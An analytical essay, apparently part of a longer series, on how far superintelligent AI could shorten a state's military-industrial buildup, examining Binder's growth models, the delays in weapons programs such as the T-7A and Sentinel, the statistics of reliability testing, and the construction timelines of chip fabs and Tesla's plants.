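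Small machines also have drawbacks. A tiny furnace loses heat faster for its volume than a large one, and someone still has to combine millions of tiny products into a rocket motor that survives launch. Developing such machines would also take experiments, which need laboratories and time. A superintelligence might solve these problems, but a state could not count on that in the first years of a buildup.

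### Where the models could fail

All these models assume that machines can do every necessary job. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examine nine objections to the idea that AI could speed up growth about tenfold, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation. Most of these objections apply more strongly to Binder's estimates, because his main case has growth of 80 percent a year, while ten times recent world growth would be roughly 30 percent.

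Binder replies that a few jobs that are hard to automate would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This is convincing for jobs that many people can learn, but less so for work such as mixing explosives safely, where a country may have only a few hundred experts and newcomers need years of training. In a short buildup, the time needed to move and train people matters more than the number available.

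His reply on diffusion, the time industry takes to adopt a working technology, has a similar weakness. He argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter because the arrival of AGI is uncertain by decades. That is reasonable for a forecast covering the whole century, but in a contest where one state leads by two years, a few years of slow adoption could use up the entire lead.

Binder is more persuasive on natural resources. He estimates that worse ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year during the first several doublings. Aluminum could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a greater problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, would cut the growth rate under emergency running from 0.79 to about 0.5 or slightly less, before accounting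 for construction lags. These calculations show that the minerals exist, but not how quickly companies could open new mines.

The growth rates do not account for order backlogs. In his later calculations, Binder allows three months for a power transformer, the time a factory takes to make one, although customers now wait years for delivery. This is correct for an economy in which transformer factories grow in step with everything else, because no backlog would form, but it is misleading for the first years, when the backlog already exists. The transition model does include scarce capacity, but it assumes a planner who can send each new machine wherever it is most useful. A real government would have to override existing contracts to do that.

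The tables are also too coarse to show many military bottlenecks. Binder uses 398 sectors, but his data on equipment and buildings cover only about 70 broader groups, so he assigns each sector its group's average. Suppose a single plant makes an essential ingredient of rocket propellant, and a second plant would take three years to build and approve. In the tables, that ingredient is a tiny part of a large industry that can expand quickly, but missile output could not grow for three years unless engineers found a substitute or got more from the existing plant.

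The growth rates are also based on a closed economy, as if American factories could make imported goods in the same way. That assumption is far from true, as a war with a major supplier would show.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly concedes this, accepting that full automation may not happen, but he regards that as a question about technology rather than economics. His calculation refutes the claim that factories and raw materials physically cannot double in a year or two, but it doesn't show whether missile output would double in that time.

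### What a short lead is worth

In Binder's transition model, a two-year lead at first gives less than half the fourfold advantage he claims for it. With a half-year lag and half of all output reinvested, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. If two equal states follow this path two years apart, then 6.6 years after the leader starts, its energy output has quadrupled and is about 1.8 times its rival's. With a one-year lead, the ratio is about 1.35.

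The leader also has to choose between making weapons and making more factories. If its factories can produce either, and it wants as many weapons as possible before its rival catches up, its best plan is to expand first and then switch entirely to weapons when 1/g years remain. At Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, 1/g is about 1.7 years, so a state with a one-year lead should build no new capacity. The table shows how many times more weapons the best plan yields than making weapons from the start.

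| Length of lead | Industry doubles every 1.2 years | Industry doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 5 years | 2.4 | 54 |

With a two-year lead and a doubling time of 1.2 years, expanding industry before making weapons produces less than 2 percent more weapons than making them from the start. Self-reproducing industry becomes decisive only if the lead lasts several years or the doubling time falls to a few months.

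This example treats industry as a single block that starts at full speed, which makes expanding first look better than it is. It also omits that machinery and metals output could double within months and that weapons production uses only a small part of a large country's industry, which favors the leader. A state that raised the share of its industrial output going to weapons from 1 to 10 percent would make ten times as many weapons without any overall growth, provided its factories could switch. In the first two years, a superintelligence might therefore contribute more by converting and rescheduling existing plants than by building more of them.

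The state that leads in AI may not have the largest industry at the start. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that when progress depends on the whole industrial base, China and the Gulf states may play a larger part, because they combine strong industry with more permissive regulation. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also from Forethought, discusses whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. On the transition path above, a rival that started with twice the leader's industry would still be producing more energy than the leader 6.6 years later, even though it began expanding two years late.

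## Designing and testing a new weapon

A factory that doubles its output every year is of little military use until it has a weapon worth making. GAO found that 43 major US programs took an average of 11 years to reach initial operational capability, the point at which some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Another 17 have yet to reach it and are expected to take about 12.4 years.

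Once engineers have a design and prototypes, they begin developmental testing, in which they look for faults and check that the weapon meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers or pilots use the weapon under realistic conditions. Officials first approve production at a low rate, usually before testing is over, and later at full rate.

Development times vary widely around the average. The F-15EX fighter, a new version of an old aircraft, started with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. New engines for the B-52 bomber will take about 14 years to reach initial capability. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion developing OCX, a control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended canceling it in late 2025. OCX is mostly software, so casting, curing and welding can have taken up very little of that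 time.

### The T-7A trainer

The T-7A Red Hawk is a two-seat jet for training fighter pilots. Boeing and the Swedish company Saab designed it digitally. A prototype flew in December 2016, which Boeing says was about three years after the work began. In September 2018 Boeing won a $9.2 billion contract, and the program calls for 351 aircraft and 46 simulators, according to Military Times' *Air Force clears T-7A Red Hawk for low-rate production* (2026).

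Progress then slowed, and the Air Force did not fly an aircraft representative of the production design until June 2023, according to DOT&E's *T-7A Advanced Pilot Training (APT)*, an annual report by the Pentagon's operational test office. The Air Force decided to start low-rate production in April 2026, though the first schedule had allowed only until December 2023. Initial operational capability slipped from 2024 to 2026 and then to 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7 Trainer's IOC Slips Again, This Time to Spring 2027*. In November 2026, *Too easy to fly?* (Seck, 2026) still gave 2027 as the earliest year the jet would enter service.

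The quick first flight was less of an achievement than it seemed. Boeing's two prototypes differ substantially from the five development aircraft that followed, so DOT&E will not use data from the prototypes in its final evaluation. Official reports give several causes for the later delays.

| Problem | Main type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Escape system | Design, exposed by ground tests | The original system for ejecting the crew did not meet minimum safety requirements. Engineers changed it and had completed 17 of 22 dynamic tests by DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report. |
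| Flight-control software | Design, exposed by flight tests | Handling at high angles of attack, with the nose pointing well above the direction of flight, needed more work. The contractor expects five more software releases before the aircraft is usable. |
| Grounded test aircraft | Parts and labor | Spare parts ran short, and problems with maintenance staff kept aircraft from flying. |
| Simulator projectors | Parts | The first projectors had faults, and the program switched to a slightly less mature type. |

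Design faults caused the most delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes the postponed production decision to problems found in testing, including some with the ejection seat. The Department of Defense's *T-7 APT* (2022) had already listed the control software, escape system and projectors as schedule risks. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the contractor's schedule still left no time to repeat a failed test, although the escape system needed at least seven more tests. A superintelligent planner would surely have produced a more realistic schedule, but that would not have delivered the aircraft any sooner.

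Contracting delayed the program mainly before 2018. In 2023, GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* put the program nearly 10 years behind its initial estimate. The slip from 2024 to 2027 accounts for only three of those years, so most of the delay arose before Boeing had a contract schedule. A smaller contracting problem remains. The contract does not require a supersonic trainer, but students might accidentally exceed the planned speed limit, so the Air Force has been trying to arrange extra tests with Boeing.

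The T-7A is a weak test of what digital methods could do, although Defense One's *Tardy Training Jet Reveals Limits of Digital Design, Air Force Says* (2023) presents it as evidence of the limits of digital design. The program uses a digital model but has no plans for a digital twin, a virtual copy that updates automatically with data from the real aircraft. Only four of the 48 programs that GAO examined were developing or planning a full twin that met GAO's standards. The T-7A's record shows that engineers with good software can still design a faulty escape system, but it is weaker evidence about a designer who understands airflow, explosives and the human body far better than they do.

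### How much of the time is thinking

The table below covers the T-7A program from contract award to April 2028, when it expects to finish operational testing of the aircraft's initial capabilities. GAO does not divide program durations into thinking and physical work, so the shares are rough guesses at how much of each period went, or will go, to design, software, analysis and decisions that the rest of the program has to wait for.

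| Period | Months | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to first Air Force test flight | 57 | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Test flight to production approval | 34 | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Approval to end of initial operational testing | 24 | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Whole program | 115 | 34% | 50% | 65% |

On these guesses, instant thinking would have cut nine and a half years to between 3.3 and 6.3 years. A better design could save more time by avoiding physical work. Every redesign of the escape system led to another round of sled tests, in which a rocket sled carries the cockpit along a track and the seat fires. A program like this one still could not achieve Aschenbrenner's hundred years of progress in less than ten unless the physical steps also became several times faster.

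More of the work is cognitive in the Sentinel program, which is to replace the Minuteman III nuclear missile. Air Force leaders once promoted it as a showcase for digital engineering. It exceeded a legal cost limit in January 2024 and has been restructuring since. Two years later, GAO found that only four of its 15 critical technologies were mature and about 18 percent of its software was written. The amount of code had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work out what the software had to do. Designers were also still working on the launch silo and the launch control center.

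A superintelligence could speed up all of that work. But several missile components had problems in ground tests, and the program still has to build the silos. It will learn sooner, without better AI, by launching its first five test missiles from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and leaving the first silo launch until 2030.

The B-21 bomber looks more successful, but there is much less evidence about it. Northrop Grumman won the contract in October 2015, and the aircraft first flew in November 2023, about two years later than Air Force officials had suggested in 2019. The B-21 does not appear in GAO's annual assessment, which leaves out some classified programs, and the public record has too little detail to sort the bomber's delays by cause.

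The Army's new assault aircraft, FLRAA, shows more clearly how long it takes to get from a digital aircraft to a flying one. The program received two virtual prototypes in July 2025. It expects to begin pre-flight tests of the first physical prototype in early 2027 and to fly it in early 2028, two and a half years after the virtual ones arrived.

### What simulation can replace

Simulation works well when engineers know the equations, can solve them accurately enough and have measurements from similar systems to check the answers. The Army, for example, uses data from two radars already in Guam to simulate its new LTAMDS air-defense radar before taking it to a test range. Officials say this reduces the risk in later hardware tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that the Pentagon considers modernized testing, including digital engineering tools, crucial to fielding weapons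 faster.

Engineers already rely on calculation for many questions that earlier generations answered by experiment, so Lavelle goes too far when he claims, in an article for the Modern War Institute, that only wind tunnels, test ranges and high-temperature chambers can confirm which ideas work. His claim is stronger where one of the conditions for good simulation is missing.

Designers usually lack data on a new material. A part's strength depends on tiny cracks and pores left by the manufacturing process. A computer can predict how a perfect sample behaves, but somebody has to make real samples and break them to find out how flawed they are.

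Airflow and heating are hard to calculate in hypersonic flight, above about five times the speed of sound. The air becomes hot enough for its molecules to break apart and react with the weapon's surface, which may wear away and change shape. The flow next to the surface can also switch from smooth to turbulent, which increases the heating several times. A small error in predicting where that happens can lead to a heat shield that fails.

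Aging raises a third difficulty, because propellants, adhesives and seals change slowly over years in storage. Engineers speed up the reactions by heating samples. For a single chemical reaction, the speed-up is:

speed-up = exp[(E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here E is the energy needed to start the reaction, R is the gas constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the storage and test temperatures in kelvin. Suppose storage is at 25°C and the test at 65°C. If E is 100 kilojoules per mole, the reaction runs about 118 times faster in the test, and a month in the oven simulates about ten years of storage. If E is 60, the reaction runs about 17.5 times faster, and simulating ten years takes about seven months. Heat may also start reactions that would never happen in storage. A superintelligence could design better aging tests, but it would need measurements to know whether a month was enough.

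### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The strongest case for simulation is the US nuclear stockpile. The United States carried out its last full nuclear test in September 1992 and has maintained a large and complicated arsenal without another. Each year, its weapons laboratories use computer models and smaller experiments to judge whether the warheads remain safe and reliable, an approach known as stockpile stewardship.

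The computer models were based on physical evidence as well as theory. The laboratories check them against records of the 1,054 nuclear tests the United States has conducted since 1945. They also inspect dismantled warheads and run experiments at specialized facilities. At Los Alamos, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock weapons as explosives crush them. Lasers at Lawrence Livermore's National Ignition Facility produce temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. Under the Nevada desert, scientists use explosives to compress plutonium in amounts and arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction.

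The laboratories also sped up plutonium aging by adding a more radioactive form of plutonium to samples, so that radiation damage built up about 16 times faster than in a warhead. This supports the view that clever experiments can shorten a wait that looks fixed, although the experiments required special material and laboratories equipped to handle it.

These facilities also need much more investment. According to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), an internal plan by the agency that maintains the warheads identified 46 investments in science and engineering facilities over 20 years.

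Stewardship mostly concerns weapons close to designs that the United States has already exploded. A new type of weapon would have no test data of its own, and data from older weapons would help less the more its design differed from theirs. Nobody has directly checked the models' predictions with a full nuclear explosion since 1992. The program therefore shows that officials can become confident enough to keep a weapon without a full test, but not how often that confidence would be right for an unfamiliar design.

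### Waiting for a wind tunnel

Hypersonic weapons involve difficult physics, and there are few places to test them. *Closing the Hypersonic Testing Loop*, from rebuilding.tech, counts roughly 40 US ground facilities suitable for developing them, including wind tunnels, thermal chambers and test tracks. Many of these facilities are decades old. When ground testing is inadequate, a simple fault, such as a broken fin or a dud booster, is more likely to waste an expensive flight.

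Flight ranges have queues too. When waits are long and uncertain, contractors approach several ranges at once, which creates duplicate reviews and lengthens the queues. Fox News likewise reports that programs often wait for scarce test facilities. A superintelligent scheduler could presumably remove the duplicates within days. It could do less about the worn equipment and obsolete parts that the Pentagon's inspector general found at the top hypersonic test facilities, as Everstine reports in *Report Highlights Issues Facing DOD's Hypersonic Test Infrastructure*.

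The Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM) program cut its planned flight tests from seven to five to keep to its five-year schedule. It has also been testing parts while still completing the design, so a failed part could force a redesign. GAO reports that the schedule has effectively no margin left, and that one significant flight failure would probably prevent the program from completing all five tests on time.

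Slower missiles can also depend on scarce test equipment. The Air Force's new nuclear cruise missile, LRSO, fell four months behind largely because the old aircraft that support its test flights were often unfit to fly, a problem that better missile design would not have fixed.

Staff shortages can also delay testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, had left the remaining employees with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. Reading test plans and analyzing results is mostly cognitive work, so this is one of the easier delays for AI to remove, if the military trusts its analysis.

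### Rocket engines designed by software

Some hardware already goes from specification to test stand very quickly. In June 2024 the Dubai company LEAP 71 announced that it had fired a small liquid-fuel rocket engine designed by its software, Noyron. The company said the engine went from final specification to manufacturing in less than two weeks, and a 3D printer then made it from a copper alloy. Unlike a language model, Noyron applies rules of physics and engineering that people wrote into it.

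LEAP 71 reported about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, roughly the weight of half a metric ton, and a longest firing of 12 seconds. It fired the engine at another company's test site in England, but the performance figures come from LEAP 71's own announcement. The results show that software can design a complicated part that works on a test stand. A missile engine would also have to survive vibration and years of storage, and work reliably despite small differences between copies. A few short firings of one engine cannot test any of that.

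The design was also one that simulation should handle well, because engineers have burned kerosene with liquid oxygen for decades and know a great deal about cooling the chamber. It is therefore good evidence that AI can shorten design work on familiar machines, but much weaker evidence about the new kinds of weapon that would matter most in a race.

### How many tests a better designer needs

The best argument that superintelligence could speed up weapons testing is that a better designer learns more from each test. Besides showing whether the weapon hit its target, a test flight can produce thousands of sensor readings that could show how close each part came to failing. A superintelligence could use these readings to correct its models and choose the next test.

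The difference can be very large. Suppose that a part must hold in at least 99 percent of launches. If engineers record only whether it holds, each trial succeeds with probability R, and n trials in a row all succeed with probability Rⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that R is at least 0.99, they need enough flawless trials that a part with exactly that reliability would have passed them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

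0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a weapon works at least 99 percent of the time takes 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one fails. At the same confidence level, showing 90 percent reliability takes 29 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9 percent takes 2,995.

Now suppose that engineers pull each part until it breaks and record the force. If breaking strengths follow a bell curve, ten of these tests can support the same claim of 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence as 299 pass-fail tests. For that, the average strength has to exceed the load in flight by about four times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the samples vary.

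The counterargument is that rare failures may not follow the curve. If one part in a hundred has a bad weld, a sample of ten has only about a 10 percent chance of including one, and the sound parts may show no sign of the problem. More intelligence does not help much if the data contain no trace of the defect. A superintelligence might predict the bad weld from how the machine works, or scan every part for it, but it would need to have thought of that defect or have the right scanner.

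Existing programs do not come close to proving high reliability by counting successful flights. The table gives the minimum reliability that could be inferred with 95 percent confidence if every flight succeeded, assuming all the missiles had the same design and flew under the same conditions.

| Weapon | Flights | Reliability shown if none fails |
|---|---|---|
| HACM, current plan | 5 | 55% |
| HACM, original plan | 7 | 65% |
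| LRSO, before operational testing | 36 | 92% |
| Replacement for the Army's Stinger missile | 240 | 98.8% |

The last row is too generous, because two companies are competing to replace the Stinger and the 240 test missiles may be split between their designs. The T-7A's escape system needs five qualification sled tests, which on their own would show a reliability of only 55 percent. No air force would accept an ejection seat on that evidence alone, so it also relies on component tests, calculations and experience with similar seats. Engineering judgment therefore already replaces most of the trials that a purely statistical proof would need.

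A superintelligence could extend this. Suppose a design either works or has a hidden defect, and the military wants to be 95 percent sure there is no defect before approving it. The number of flawless tests needed then depends on how likely a defect was before testing.

| Chance of a hidden defect before testing | Tests needed if the defect causes 1 failure in 20 | Tests needed if the defect causes 1 failure in 100 |
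|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 | 293 |
| 10% | 15 | 75 |
| 5% or less | 0 | 0 |

A designer that makes fewer mistakes therefore needs far fewer tests. However, the military can only learn how often an AI makes mistakes by testing things it has designed. A new AI could build a record quickly on cheap small drones, but that record might not show how often it would make mistakes on a hypersonic missile. The first weapons a superintelligence designs might therefore need almost as many tests as before, with the number falling only for later weapons.

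The trials can run at the same time. A state with 299 cheap drones and a large enough test range could fly them all within days. But 299 PrSM missiles would be about three times as many as the program had delivered by July 2026. Trials of expensive weapons are limited mostly by the supply of test articles and ranges, so the limit would ease as factories and ranges expanded.

A state in a hurry could also accept less reliable weapons and fire more of them. If two missiles each work 90 percent of the time, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one works, and showing 90 percent reliability takes 29 flawless trials, while showing 99 percent takes 299. This approach suits drones and interceptors better than crewed aircraft or nuclear weapons. The 99 percent figure assumes that the two missiles fail independently. If a software error or a bad batch of propellant disables one, it may well disable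 both, and firing a third from the same batch would not help.

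## Building and equipping factories

Once a weapon has passed its tests, the military needs plants that can make it in quantity. If existing plants are too small, construction crews have to build new ones, suppliers have to deliver the machines, and engineers have to get them working together. Chip factories (fabs) are a useful example of how long this can take, because they are among the most complicated plants anyone builds and their owners announce dates for these steps. Most weapons can use older chips, so new fabs would matter to a buildup mainly by supplying the computers that run the AI and the robots.

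### From groundbreaking to output

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) compares 635 semiconductor factories, or fabs, built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production began 682 days after construction started. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620. The U.S. average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, compared with 642 in Taiwan in the 2010s.

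Fab size does not explain the American delay. China's 32 largest fabs took an average of 655 days, and the United States built none that large. The figures leave out the time spent on permits and other work before construction, so the full wait was longer everywhere. They also exclude extensions to existing fabs.

Later figures come from Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at Exyte, which has helped build close to 300 fabs. According to Semiconductor Digest, he put the time from permits and design to the first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. His example from Taiwan, a very large fab, took about 20 months. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the longer American timeline to slow permits and crews that do not build around the clock. Blaschitz gave experience as one of the main reasons.

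The Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, began building its first Arizona chip factory in April 2021, according to a fact sheet reproduced by SemiWiki. Test wafers followed in April 2024, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *Wafer production underway at TSMC’s Phoenix factory; Q1 earnings beat expectations*. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* dates volume production to late 2024, but the case study *Epilogue* (2026) dates it to early 2025. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that TSMC had trouble finding enough skilled people to install the equipment and that workers complained about safety and management.

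The table compares fabs with an arms plant and three of the fastest large projects of recent years.

| Plant | Construction start to first output | Volume or full production |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs in Taiwan, 2010s average | 21 months | No average available |
| Fabs in China, 2010s average | 22 months | No average available |
| Fabs in the United States, 2010s average | 30 months | No average available |
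| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 36 months (test wafers) | About 43 months |
| TSMC's second Arizona fab | Not yet producing | About 56 months (planned) |
| Rheinmetall's shell plant, Germany | 18 months | About three years (planned) |
| Tesla's car plant, Shanghai | 12 months | Planned for the following year |
| Tesla's grid-battery plant, Shanghai | 9 months | Not included |
| xAI's first Colossus data center | 4 months | Not included |

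The German arms company Rheinmetall broke ground on its artillery shell plant at Unterlüß in February 2024 and opened it in August 2025. It expected to reach full output of 350,000 shells a year only in 2027, even with the advantage of already making weapons and ammunition at the site.

### What the fastest builders already had

Construction of Tesla's Shanghai car plant began on 7 January 2019, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *China-made Tesla Model Y Project was officially launched in Shanghai*. Tesla handed the first 15 cars to employees on 30 December, according to Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019).

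The 168 days for which Tesla's Shanghai plant is famous were working days, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time*. With a five-day week, that is nearly eight months. The count ends with the final electrical work, according to PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020), not with the first car. *The AI Industrial Explosion* omits "working" and cites the plant as an example of construction in about six months. This error does not affect Binder's main growth estimate, which allows a year for a factory.

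Tesla put up the building for its Shanghai factory in seven months. Inspectors approved it in August 2019, before Tesla had installed the assembly lines (Liao 2019, *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line*). Equipping the factory and assembling the first cars took another four months.

Tesla moved this quickly partly because it had settled much in advance. It signed the deal with Shanghai in July 2018 and acquired the land that year, and national ministries supported the project. The first cars came 17 months after the deal.

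The plant also made a car that Tesla already knew how to build. Suppliers such as Panasonic provided the battery cells, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Gigafactory 3 Progress* (2020). Monika, a writer for the trade site Gasgoo, reported that the official plan was to finish the stamping, body, paint and assembly workshops in September 2019 and the seat, powertrain and motor workshops in March 2020. So Tesla planned to start assembling cars before the plant could make some of their main parts.

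Five years later, Tesla was even faster with a plant for large batteries that store power for electricity grids. It started construction in May 2024 and made the first battery nine months later, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. By then, Tesla knew the district and already made similar batteries in California.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reported a still shorter time for Colossus, its first large data center, in Memphis. In 2024 it set up 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. It did not need to put up a building, because it moved into a former appliance factory. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in mobile gas turbines. The chips were a standard Nvidia model that was already in mass production.

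These projects show that a large plant can start production within a year when its owner has a site, permits, power and a proven product. A state could prepare the same things before a crisis. The projects are weaker evidence for a plant that makes a new explosive or a new kind of rocket motor, because engineers would also have to develop the production process.

Musk wants to build a chip complex called Terafab in Texas. An analyst quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) expects it to take five to ten years. TSMC might sublease part of the site, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), so even Musk may turn to a company that already knows how to run a fab.

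### Inside a fab project

Most of the cost of a chip factory is equipment. Exyte estimates that a large factory costs more than $20 billion, of which $4 to $6 billion pays for the facility. The clean room, a hall with filtered air that keeps dust off the chips, can cover 40,000 square meters and hold 2,000 machines. Each machine needs about 50 connections for power, gases, water and chemicals.

| Step | How long it can take | What fills the time |
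|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12–18 months for large US projects | Decisions |
| Shell | At least 14 months at TSMC's second Arizona fab | Physical work |
| Clean room and utilities | Part of the two to three years TSMC allows for construction | Physical work by specialists |
| Tool delivery | Depends on earlier orders | Queues and manufacturing |
| Installation | About a year at the second Arizona fab | Physical work and checks |
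| Yield improvement and expansion of output | One to two years | Production runs, with analysis between them |

The permit figure comes from a 2017 report by US presidential advisers, which CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites. Local opposition can add to the wait. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* describes three US chip projects, by Micron, Amkor and SK hynix, that had public funding but had not started construction. An AI could write a permit application overnight and without errors, but only the government could speed up the decision.

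Owners can also cause long waits, as TSMC did at its second Arizona fab. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that construction had started and that production would begin in 2026. Builders placed the last steel beam in February 2024, according to GPEC's *TSMC Arizona achieves ‘topping’ milestone on second fab* (2024). In October 2026, TSMC was still moving in and installing machines and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

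More than two and a half years after the last beam went up, TSMC's second Arizona fab had no production line. Physical work cannot explain all of that delay. TSMC had planned to start production in 2028 but moved the date to 2027 because American customers asked it to hurry, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The original schedule therefore contained some slack.

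TSMC has also cut the time it needs to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which cites a Taiwanese newspaper. The article attributes the reduction to the company's growing experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management. A superintelligence might supply much of that knowledge from the start.

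However, some of the knowledge is not written down. Blaschitz said construction drawings in Taiwan leave out half of what Western drawings contain, because the crews do the same work every day and don't need the detail. An AI could give every inexperienced worker step-by-step instructions, which might replace part of this skill. Blaschitz's remedy is to commission the fab virtually, using a digital copy to find mistakes before anyone pours concrete.

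The last step is to raise the yield, the share of chips that work. A wafer spends about 90 days in a leading-edge fab, according to figures in the third part of Binder's series. Engineers who waited for finished wafers after every change could complete only about four rounds a year. In practice, they measure wafers during production and test several changes at once. A superintelligence should need fewer rounds because it would guess better.

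Copying a proven process avoids much of this work. TSMC was already making the same generation of chips in Taiwan, and the Arizona fab's yields matched those of its Taiwanese plants by the time volume production began. Developing a new generation, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A buildup that copied existing plants would therefore be much faster than one that also tried to improve the technology.

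### Why backlogs matter when each item is quick to make

A plant also needs equipment that other industries want. In 2025, buyers of large power transformers typically waited two to three years, and makers of large gas turbines were taking orders for delivery around 2029 or 2030. Lead times for machine tools and other factory machinery vary more. Binder gives a range from weeks for standard machinery to over a year for specialized items.

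Binder's growth rates leave out such backlogs and count only the time it takes to make each item. He allows three months for a transformer, nine to twelve months for an airframe, and a year for a ship's hull.

But a backlog can still hold up a whole buildup. Suppose a country's factories make 100 large transformers a year, take three months to build each one, and have 300 on order. A new customer would therefore wait three years. The government could put its own orders first and get its first transformer in three months. If the buildup needs 400 transformers, though, the last one would arrive after four years, even if nobody else got any.

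Only more output shortens that wait. If the factories can double their capacity after one year, they deliver 400 transformers in two and a half years. But the expansion may need machine tools or special steel from suppliers with their own backlogs, in which case it could easily take two years instead of one.

Backlogs are a much greater obstacle to an industrial explosion, in which every sector expands at once, than to a weapons program that takes a small share of national output. If the government needs only 25 transformers, it can get them all within about half a year by taking priority over other customers, who wait slightly longer. Backlogs matter most for a small weapons program when only the military buys the scarce item, because the government has no other customers to move ahead of.

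Better planning can also prevent a backlog. TSMC said in July 2026 that it did not foresee any bottlenecks in its expansion, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. A superintelligence could forecast needs across thousands of suppliers and place orders early, but it would face the longest queues at the start because it could not have ordered anything before it existed.

### The AI industry's own expansion

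The companies with the most capable AI have enormous sums of money and urgently need more hardware, yet in 2026 they reported shortages of electricity and memory chips. On the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst told chief executive C.C. Wei that customers saw wafers as their biggest constraint. Wei answered that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, with "no shortcuts". He expected supply to remain very tight.

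Spending more had limited effect in the short run. In July, TSMC raised its investment budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. But if a fab takes three to five years to reach high volume, construction of most of the new fabs supplying chips in 2026 began between 2021 and 2023. The shortage therefore resulted partly from companies' demand forecasts at the time.

TSMC got some extra output sooner by converting machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one, shifting work between production lines and getting more wafers from existing fabs. Such improvements need much less construction than new fabs do. TSMC expected revenue to grow by slightly more than 40 percent in 2026, although revenue also depends on prices and on which chips customers buy.

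This is good evidence that the AI of 2026, even with ample money, did not make a leading-edge fab quick to build, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The AI companies do not build the fabs, and TSMC's account does not indicate how much its builders used AI. TSMC also has reasons for caution that a state in an arms race would not have. An idle fab is very expensive for a private company, and Wei said that the schedule for the latest $100 billion of investment in Arizona would depend on the market.

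Power supply raises similar doubts about who would make the decisions. In January 2026, Wei said he was worried that Taiwan might not have enough electricity for TSMC's expansion, and the economy ministry replied that there was no need to worry. An AI could more easily settle such a disagreement about forecasts than build the power stations.

### How fast construction could become

If superhuman planning made it possible to build American fabs as fast as Blaschitz's example from Taiwan, construction would take 20 months instead of 38. This is a modest expectation for a superintelligence, since people have already done it. But in the one-sector model with a construction lag, it would shorten the doubling time only from about 20 months to 16, assuming all capital takes as long to build as a fab.

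Going much further would take more labor as well as better plans. Exyte estimates that building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Doing 35 million hours of work in 20 months takes about 10,500 people working full time. The same number of robots, each working 8,000 hours a year at a human pace, could do it in five months.

That calculation supports Binder's estimate that robot crews could put up a factory in three to six months, but it assumes that all the work can proceed at once. Electricians cannot wire a clean room until its walls are up, and only so many machines can be moved through the doors in a day. Builders can avoid some of these delays by making large sections elsewhere and joining them on site, but they would still need factories to make the sections and cranes to lift them.

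Chemical and physical processes then set a minimum time. Binder's list includes hardening concrete, curing furnace linings, conditioning catalysts, and gradually raising yields in a fab. For 19 industries, including chemicals and chipmaking, he adds time for getting a finished plant to work properly, and assumes that AI would cut this time to about a third. No measurements yet support that reduction. The assumption matters for weapons because plants that make explosives and propellants are chemical plants.

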